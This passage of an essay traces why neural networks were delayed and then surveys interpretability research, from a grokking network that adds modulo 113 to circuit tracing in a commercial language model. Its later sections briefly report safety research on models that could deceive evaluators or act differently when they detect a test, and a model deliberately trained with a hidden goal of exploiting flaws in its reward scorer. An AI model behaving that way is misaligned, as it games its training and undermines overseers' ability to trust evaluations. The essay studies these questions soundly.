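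If Minsky or Ho had backed Werbos in 1972, connectionists might have had backpropagation ten years before Rumelhart found it, and fourteen years before most of them read about it. Papert told Olazaran this would have made no difference. He said that everybody already knew about hill-climbing but nobody paid attention to it, and that anyone who wanted to work on backpropagation would have got little funding. But in the same answer, he said that people could have run the 1986 experiments without much funding even in the 1960s. If so, lack of money would not have stopped them, and we still need to explain why nobody paid attention. Papert also makes the method sound more obvious than it was, since Widrow had spent years looking for a similar one.

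### Rumelhart and Hinton

After a conference in 1979, Rumelhart decided to spend five years finding out whether networks were worth pursuing, and he, McClelland and Hinton went through the literature together for six months. He had read *Perceptrons* and come away wondering why nobody could train a network with more than one layer. In 1982 he extended Widrow's rule by treating the units as if they were linear and then replacing them with smooth ones, and he realized only afterwards that this was gradient descent.

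Here *Perceptrons* seems to have helped the research it criticised. Olazaran calls the book a positive contribution in that it left the next generation with one clearly stated problem. Widrow told him that it created more interest in neural networks than before, though "in a negative way". The effect was probably modest, because the Californian groups had identified the same problem by 1965. But those groups had left the field, and a newcomer in 1979 was more likely to read a famous book than an old technical report.

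People who badly wanted networks to succeed then made almost no use of Rumelhart's discovery for about three years. Hinton told Rumelhart it would not work. He first raised Rosenblatt's problem of identical hidden units, which random starting weights solve. He also expected the method to get stuck in local minima. At a meeting in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready on backpropagation but chose to speak about another method.

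Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, which he had developed with Terrence Sejnowski. Its units switch on and off at random, and its learning rule comes from statistical physics. In 1995 he still called it "the nicest piece of theory I'll ever do". But it was very slow, and Sejnowski found that backpropagation was about ten times faster. After more than a year of trying to improve the Boltzmann machine, Hinton asked his students to program backpropagation instead. They all refused, partly because real neurons do not send continuous signals, so he did it himself in a weekend.

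Hinton nearly gave up again. His first test had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and the network had to turn on the output that matched the active input. Three all-or-nothing units can do this only by using all eight combinations of on and off, from 000 to 111. Hinton looked for that code in the weights, did not find it, and concluded that the method had failed. Then he saw that the error was zero. The network had solved the task with values between on and off, which he had not expected.

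Hinton supported neural networks, so the critics are not to blame for these three years. The delay shows that a preference for elegant theory can hold up a useful method even among its supporters. It also suggests that part of the decade after 1972 would have been lost even if people had welcomed Werbos's work.

### What the computers could have done

A good computer of 1970 could have trained the symmetry network in minutes. NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, is a harder test of Papert's claim. It also matters more historically because it impressed the public and appeared on prime-time television.

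Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each letter, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network had 18,629 weights, so each letter took about 112,000 operations. The network pronounced most of its training text correctly after about 50,000 words. At five letters a word, that is 250,000 letters and 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. Rounding up to 10¹¹ leaves room for longer training and for moving numbers around.

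The IBM 7090, a large scientific computer first delivered in 1959, could do at most about 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. A program that averaged 40,000 operations a second would have trained NETtalk in about 29 days. The weights would have fitted into the machine's 32,768 words of memory. But the training method also kept a running average of the changes to each weight, so the programmer would have had to pack two numbers into each word.

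A single successful training run of NETtalk would have taken an IBM 7090 one month. IBM charged about $63,500 a month for a typical 7090, more than the $40,000 or $50,000 that Denicoff said the Office of Naval Research could offer. Researchers seldom get such a network right on the first attempt, and twenty trial runs would have occupied the whole machine for over a year and a half. So a 7090 could have trained NETtalk in 1960, but hardly anyone could have afforded to develop the network on one. By the early 1970s, when Werbos had his method, faster machines had made the project reasonable.

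The total is very different for the 2012 ImageNet network, which took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Running one photograph through it takes about 1.45 billion operations, and training on that photograph takes about three times as many. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, gives the same total.

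| Hardware | Assumed operations per second | NETtalk | 2012 ImageNet network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM 7090 (1959) | 40,000 | 29 days | 370,000 years |
| CDC 6600 supercomputer (1964) | 1 million | 28 hours | 15,000 years |
| Cray-2 supercomputer (1985) | 1 billion | 2 minutes | 15 years |
| Two graphics processors (2012) | 1 trillion | 0.1 seconds | 5 days |

The speeds are rough, but an error of a factor of ten would not change the conclusion. Researchers could have produced the small demonstrations of the 1980s at least ten years earlier, but no amount of encouragement would have made the 2012 result possible then. Data was just as scarce. Even at the reduced size Krizhevsky used, the photographs fill about 240 gigabytes, or some 6,000 reels of the best computer tape of 1970, and people would have had to scan and label them all.

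More money would have brought the large results somewhat sooner. If the price of computing halves every two years, a group with ten times the budget can afford a given calculation six to seven years earlier. Critics did not necessarily delay the field by that much, because a network researcher in the 1990s with ten times the money would still have needed the photographs.

A better argument that these sums understate the possible delay is that, with more researchers in the 1990s, someone might have found more efficient methods earlier and used slower machines. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the methods of 2019 could match the 2012 network with 44 times less computing. With those methods, a good desktop computer of 2002, doing 2 billion operations a second, would have needed only about two months.

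Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers found the designs that later replaced the 2012 network by trying one combination of parts after another, and each trial took a lot of computing. People with slow computers could not have tried as many. Liu also asks what researchers of the 1970s could have made with backpropagation, and considers its absence a personal tragedy for Widrow and Rosenblatt but "hardly a tragedy" for the study of networks. That is a little too dismissive, since a working NETtalk in 1975 would surely have attracted people to the field, but Liu is probably right about useful products.

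### When connectionist work fell and rose

Publication counts are a better guide to when the field shrank than memories or calculations of what might have happened. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared the influence of connectionist and symbolic research using Web of Science, a large index of academic papers. Their searches in February 2018 found 106,278 connectionist papers, using terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning", and 65,522 symbolic ones, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp". They then counted the publications that each set of papers cites and plotted the ratio of the two counts from 1935 to 2005. The curve begins before most of the search terms existed, so its dates must be those of the cited works.

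Connectionist work leads in the early years. Symbolic work leads from about the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work is clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. The shift to symbolic work fits the departures from Stanford and SRI, which also came before *Perceptrons*. Connectionist work regained the lead later than one might expect, since backpropagation had by then been famous for about ten years.

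However, the ratio can fall even while connectionist work is growing. Suppose the connectionist papers cite 30 works from one year and 300 from ten years later, while the symbolic papers cite 60 and then 900. Connectionist work has grown tenfold, but the ratio has fallen from a half to a third. Something like this may have happened in the 1980s, when expert systems were booming and neural networks were reviving.

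The counts also depend on hindsight. A 2017 deep-learning paper that cites a 1943 article adds to the connectionist total for 1943, while a good but forgotten paper from 1975 adds nothing. Web of Science has abstracts only for papers from about 1991 onwards, which further biases both sets towards recent authors. Some of the search terms are also imprecise. Statisticians, for example, use "minimax" in work unrelated to symbolic AI.

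Cardon and colleagues' searches leave out support vector machines, the networks' main rival from the mid-1990s. This may be why they show connectionism gaining on symbolic AI while machine-learning conferences were turning network papers away. Engineers and scientists in many fields were using networks by then. The curve helps date these changes, but a decline would look the same whether critics, computers or funders had caused it.

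### Japan, the Soviet Union and speech recognition

If the objection had caused most of the delay, networks should have advanced faster where people pressed it less. Japanese researchers seem to have paid the American dispute little attention. In 1968 Amari reported a simulation by his student Saito of a network with two trainable layers, which learned to separate patterns that a single unit cannot. Fukushima built layered vision networks from 1969 onwards. Neither line of work set off a boom. Saito's small demonstration did not lead to large ones in the 1970s, which suggests that a similar one in the United States might not have done so either. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Japanese researchers did not have American budgets and computers.

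In the Soviet Union, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had a way to train many layers by 1965. Each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and fits the formula

a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv

to the desired answers. The trainer keeps the units that do best on fresh examples and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer, and stops adding layers when the results no longer improve. A single unit can learn exclusive-or this way, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the right answer for all four patterns.

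Four-input parity shows a limit of Ivakhnenko's method, which trains one layer at a time. Two layers could compute it, with one unit taking the exclusive-or of the first pair of inputs, another doing the same for the second pair, and a third combining their answers. But knowing any two of the inputs leaves the chance of an odd total at exactly one half, so no first-layer unit looks better than any other, and the method has no basis for choosing which to keep. Backpropagation can overcome this because it adjusts both layers together. Ivakhnenko's method was useful for forecasting and modelling, but it was not a substitute for backpropagation.

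Alexander Galushkin published a monograph in Moscow on training multilayer networks in 1974, the year of Werbos's thesis. *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution* compares the two works. Soviet researchers had control theory, a method for building deep networks and perhaps something close to backpropagation, but they did not start the revival. They also had worse computers, so we cannot use their case to separate the effect of critics from that of hardware.

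Network research survived the 1970s in psychology, where the objection should have caused the most delay because explanations matter most there. A psychologist, Rumelhart, also gave connectionists their training method.

Speech recognition allows the closest comparison with computer vision. Since the 1980s, speech engineers had judged systems mainly by the share of words they got wrong, and the best systems used statistical models that nobody valued for their insight into language. Engineers would not have required a network with a lower error rate to explain anything. Several groups tried networks around 1990, but the networks did not replace the standard method. In 2011, a year before the ImageNet result, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep network to cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

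Cheque reading supports the same conclusion. Banks needed only the amounts, and they adopted LeCun's networks in the 1990s because the task was narrow and examples were plentiful. Networks succeeded with speech and photographs once graphics processors and large datasets became available. The comparison between speech and photographs is imperfect, because Hinton's students worked on both and a general shortage of network researchers would have held back both fields. But any extra delay caused by vision reviewers in particular was probably short.

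### Estimates for each period

| Period | What might have come earlier | Delay due to the objection | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958–1969 | A method for training hidden units | Little or none | Fairly high |
| 1969–1986 | Small networks trained by backpropagation | Up to five years, probably less | Low |
| 1986–1995 | Wider use of networks | Little or none | Fairly high |
| 1995–2012 | The decisive results in vision | Up to three years, probably about one | Moderate |
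| After 2012 | Large language models | None that anyone has documented | High |

Before 1969, the people who most wanted a training method searched for one with funding and equipment, but did not find it. Removing one kind of criticism would hardly have changed that.

Up to 1986, the objection could have delayed research by at most ten years, the time between Werbos's visit to Minsky and Rumelhart's discovery. The figure of five years comes from giving the objection half the blame, which is a high estimate because most of the reasons Werbos heard were of other kinds. Confidence in the figure is low because it depends so much on a few conversations that the participants described long afterwards. Also, no one can count the students who never took up networks because a teacher had said there was nothing to learn from them.

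Hardware and data limit how much earlier the 2012 result could have come. Two graphics processors from 2007 might have trained the network in about a month, if it had fitted into their smaller memories, but Fei-Fei Li's group did not release ImageNet until 2009. Someone could perhaps have assembled a similar dataset a little sooner, though Li's group relied on an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened only in 2005.

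These delays should not be added together. If Werbos had found a sponsor in 1972, psychologists might have argued about the past tense in the 1970s instead of the 1980s, and there would have been more experienced network researchers by the 1990s, but those researchers would still have had to wait for the photographs and the processors.

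## Interpretability as a scientific goal after deep learning's success

When Larry Ho told Werbos to prove some theorems first, he made understanding a condition that a method must meet before anyone pursues it. Researchers can also treat understanding as a goal, and study a method that already works to find out how. The 2013 paper that called the lack of insight into vision networks "deeply unsatisfactory" took this approach and introduced a new tool for looking inside them. Requiring understanding first can stop people from developing a method that would have worked, whereas seeking it afterward mostly risks wasting the time of the people who do so. So if the explanatory-insight objection did delay neural networks by a few years, that is a reason to drop the requirement, but hardly a reason to stop trying to understand them.

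Standards of understanding also change. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson points out that a model scientists don't understand today may make sense to them later, once they have better tools and concepts. A strong preference for intelligible models can therefore steer a field away from good new ideas. Thompson still thinks scientists should give intelligibility some weight when choosing between models, which seems a reasonable compromise.

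### The Bitter Lesson

Some people in AI draw a stronger conclusion from the history, often citing the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps for a while, but that general methods that use more computation eventually work better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. When a program that relied on deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many chess researchers were dismayed and complained that people do not play chess that way.

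The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), objecting that the successful vision networks contained a good deal of human knowledge, because people had designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton had mentioned convolution, which is a fairly large exception to his argument.

Even if Sutton's lesson is entirely right, it is only about what people should build into a system. Working out how a trained network chooses its chess moves does not make it play worse, so this research conflicts with following his lesson only because both take researchers' time.

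Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If this is true of trained networks, the search for simple explanations of them will mostly fail. But the history of chess and Go programs shows only that the theories people wrote down in advance were not good enough. A network that beats those theories might still work in a way that people can describe afterwards. Symmetry is one of the topics on Sutton's list, and the symmetry network of the 1980s found a method simple enough to state in a sentence, though that network was tiny and can't settle what large ones contain.

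### The failures that history leaves out

Neural networks succeeded without a theory, but this is weak evidence that a lack of theory does no harm, because people remember the unexplained methods that worked and forget most of those that did not. Suppose researchers try 200 methods, and five of the 20 with a good theory work, as do nine of the 180 without one. Most of the successes then come from unexplained methods, even though having a theory raises the chance of success from 5% to 25%.

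Nobody has the real figures, but there were failures, including many early perceptron experiments. Some methods with good theories, such as Widrow's adaptive filters, did very well, while others, such as Hinton's Boltzmann machine, lost to a less elegant method.

This bias weakens the claim that theory is useless, but it does not justify requiring theory. In the invented example, a rule against unexplained methods would have excluded nine of the 14 methods that worked. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on what is lost when a method fails, which in the 1980s was some computer time for a few researchers.

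### A network that adds on a circle

Addition modulo 113 wraps around to 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with over 200,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it fairly suddenly began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

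Neel Nanda examined the weights and worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes an angle of 360° × ka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles A and B of the two numbers, using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
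3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C). This is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if c is wrong.
4. It does this for five frequencies, adds up the scores for each possible answer, and favours the answer with the highest total.

Angles suit the task because adding whole turns doesn't change an angle, just as adding 113 doesn't change the answer. With k = 14, for example, 50 becomes about 70° and 80 becomes about 328°, leaving out whole turns. They add up to about 398°, which is equivalent to 38°, the angle for the right answer, 17. But the angle for 25, a wrong answer, is only about 3° away, so a single frequency barely separates the two. The table shows how the network's five frequencies together solve this problem, if they all count equally.

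| Answer to 50 + 80 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the right one wins easily.

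Nanda and his colleagues first noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. This was only suggestive, because a network can contain a pattern without using it. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. To test whether the network used the pattern, the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the formula's values. The average error (−ln p for the right answer) rose by only 3%, and the network still got just as many sums right.

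They also tested the ten patterns of activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. Keeping only these patterns halved the error. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

This is much stronger evidence than the cluster diagrams of the 1980s. The exhaustive search of an exclusive-or network found many incompatible explanations, and nobody has shown that Nanda's is the only possible one. But any rival explanation would have to account for why the formula can replace so much of the network without hurting its performance. The opacity version of the objection no longer holds for this network, at least.

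Nanda and his colleagues also explained the sudden improvement. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training using only the five frequencies. This score began to improve long before the network's answers to unfamiliar sums did. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the new method grew alongside the memorised answers. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The measure only works in hindsight because it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, and Nanda and his colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

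Later researchers have studied how general the explanation is. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended it to other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms even for modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

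The explanation has also proved useful for design. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) built the circle into a network so that it would skip the long memorising phase, and tested whether the speed-up carried over to multiplication. Sutton might call this building in a discovery, and it is unclear whether it would help with anything larger. The company Goodfire has a more general plan for large models. Its *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability tools to find out what a piece of training data would teach a model, and then changing what the model learns from it.

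### How far explanation reaches in language models

Language models are much harder to explain, partly because a single hidden unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a more interpretable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Ideally, each of the substitute's 30 million features responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains how to draw a graph of which features influence which others on a given prompt.

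One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had worked out the state on the way to the answer. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so this intermediate step was only part of how the model reached its answer.

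In another prompt, the researchers requested a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Because models produce text one word at a time, few people would have guessed that they choose a rhyme in advance. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

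Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure that depends on what they counted as satisfying. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute model they analyzed does not match the original exactly, and the method takes for granted which earlier words the model attends to. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even on simple prompts.

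So the objection that neural networks are opaque is false for the adding network, whose formula covers every possible sum. It is still largely true for language models, though less so than it was. The Dallas graph, for example, explains only part of one answer.

### Urgent or misguided?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that interpretability research is urgent. He wrote that developers cannot predict harmful behaviour or rule it out because they do not know how their models work. He also argued that testing a model's behaviour is a poor way to find deception, because a deceptive model would try to pass the test, and compared such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

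Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, and expected to have one within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the models' abilities. Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

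Amodei's company sells the models he was worried about, and he hoped interpretability would give it a commercial advantage, but neither fact makes his argument wrong. His timetable is harder to defend, because his own researchers had written a month earlier that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety.

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued almost the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compared large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They also pointed out that a model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation people can grasp might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, in which models are most likely to do something dangerous.

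The adding network supports part of this argument, because its 200,000 weights have a short explanation and a programmer could replace the whole network with one line of code. But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to summarise everything a model contains. Researchers can explain how a model looks up a capital and combines it with another fact, even though the model needs many weights to store the world's capitals. The argument is stronger against anyone who hopes to guarantee good behaviour, because a guarantee has to cover unusual cases.

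Hendrycks and Hiscott also reviewed earlier interpretability research. A 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's decision, found that some hardly changed when researchers scrambled layers of the network. Such a map cannot explain what the network has learned. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most excited one unit of a language model, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. The parts they identified did less well when the question's format changed slightly.

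These are real failures, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh when they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Researchers correctly predicted that changing Texas to California inside a commercial model would change its answer to Sacramento. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that this result has not made any model safer.

They recommended representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it study patterns of activity across many units and use those patterns to control behaviour, without tracing every step. They still try to learn about a model from its internal activity, so the disagreement is mainly about how much detail researchers need.

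### Google DeepMind's turn to practical aims

By the end of 2025 Nanda, who had explained the adding network thoroughly, was leading a team at Google DeepMind that had given up on explaining large models as fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was disappointed by progress towards full explanations, both its own and other people's. Existing methods also struggled with what mattered most by then, such as models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The team had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features. In one test, these had been worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

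The team now starts with a practical problem, such as finding a hidden goal deliberately trained into a model. It tries the simplest methods first and judges its work by measurable success. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how a Claude model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. In an excerpt from *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he sees no realistic route to the robust guarantees some people want.

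This nearly reverses the old dispute. Critics used to ask what people could learn from a network that worked, whereas Nanda's team asks what people can do with an explanation. Research that aimed at understanding must now also be useful, and this requirement could exclude good work, as the old one could. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the research that survives will be whatever beat a baseline, "not whatever produced understanding". *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that a team can improve on a measurable proxy for safety while moving further from safety itself.

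A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. This argument has the same weakness as the one from the success of neural networks, because people forget those who pursued deep theories and found nothing. A better reply to Nanda's team is that curiosity-driven research costs little compared with training models, so the field can fund some of it alongside practical work. The team seems to agree, since it still allows exploratory projects, but it wants them to have a time limit and end with a practical test.

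Some engineers doubt that they need explanations. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a set of replies from Stanford, attributes to them the view that "analysis is overrated" and that concrete results should guide the field. It also replies to sceptics who think explanation is impossible, arguing that networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they behave deterministically. The comparison is encouraging, but people designed only the training, not the mechanisms it produced.

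### Can an opaque model explain the world?

Scientists who use neural networks often want to understand something other than the network, such as the weather or a disease. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list learning about the world by studying what a network has learned about it as one of the field's hopes. This would be the best answer to the task version of the objection. It also requires some idea of what counts as an explanation, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field should examine such ideas more carefully.

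In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that scientists can gain understanding from a model without knowing how it works inside. For instance, if a climate program computes factorials (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), a scientist can use it to understand the climate without knowing which method it uses to multiply the numbers. Sullivan thought the usual limit on understanding is weak evidence connecting the model to the thing it models.

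Sullivan's critics replied that a factorial is a known function with a short definition. Nobody has such a definition of "looks like a handwritten 7", and even a small picture of 28 by 28 black or white squares can take about 10²³⁶ forms. Scientists know only that a digit-reading network has usually been right so far, and it might be relying on a coincidence in the data.

In the 1990s, as Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system, which printed its rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers could not tell what else the network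 had learned, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read. This is a rare documented case in which opacity kept a network out of use. It also suggests that Sullivan's two problems are hard to separate, because the researchers needed to see inside the network to judge how well it matched the world.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, asks when a scientist can use a network's prediction to understand why something happened. There has to be a correct explanation, and the scientist has to accept it for good reasons and be able to reason with it. A weather network might predict tomorrow's temperature very well, but the scientist can state only that certain measurements went in and a certain number came out. The network may contain a law of nature or a chain of causes, but usually nobody knows whether it does, so nobody can accept the explanation or use it.

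Beisbart discusses an apparent counterexample in which researchers trained a network on the movements of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The description also partly fits Nanda's work, since he could recognise the sines and cosines only because mathematicians had already studied them. But unlike the planet researchers, he had not built that knowledge into the network.

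Beisbart concludes that a network's prediction seldom explains anything by itself, but that scientists can use a network in an investigation that does. For example, they can train a model on past temperatures and then run it with and without the effect of human emissions. If only the run with emissions reproduces the observed warming, and the model represents the climate accurately, they have evidence that emissions caused it. This seems right, and it fits the case of Centaur, which helped psychologists find a better theory although it was not one itself. Sullivan is right that opaque models can contribute to understanding, though someone still has to find the explanation, as the critics say.

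### Safety and the missing theory

When the pneumonia researchers rejected the network, they again required understanding, but for using a network on patients rather than for developing one. People who worry about the safety of language models often want a similar requirement. A developer who calls a model safe is making a claim about situations that nobody has tested, which revives the missing-theory version of the objection.

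Testing alone supports such a claim only weakly. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. If people then use it a million times a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. This limit also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which is false if users are more inventive than the testers or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

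An explanation of the mechanism could do better. Nanda's formula gives a reason to expect the right answer to every sum, including the 70% that the network never saw in training. For language models, interpretability offers much less. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If the available tools would detect such a goal only a quarter of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to 7.7%. With tools that would detect it 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that finding nothing with their present methods would justify only "a very modest update".

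They also examined a model that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, that system gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Features linked to the flaws were active in every conversation with the assistant, and suppressing them changed the recommendation to vegetables. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

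Scaling laws, such as the curve that Kaplan and his colleagues measured in 2020, come closer to a general theory of the method than anything Minsky and Papert had. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their average error per token:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other two terms show how much adding weights or text could reduce the error. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was large but had been trained on relatively little text, so the researchers used about the same amount of computing to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text.

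| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Error due to size | Error due to limited text | Predicted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did perform better, although it was a quarter of the size. This is a real answer to part of the missing-theory complaint.

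But the formula, like Kaplan's curve, is a fit to results and predicts only average error. Nanda and colleagues note that language models' scores on particular tasks can jump abruptly while their average error falls smoothly. They also cite a 2022 study in which a model as little as 30% larger could start exploiting flaws in its reward. Their own adding network replaced one method with another over thousands of training passes while its error on familiar and unfamiliar sums stayed flat. Average error would also hardly change if a language model did something disastrous in one conversation out of a million.
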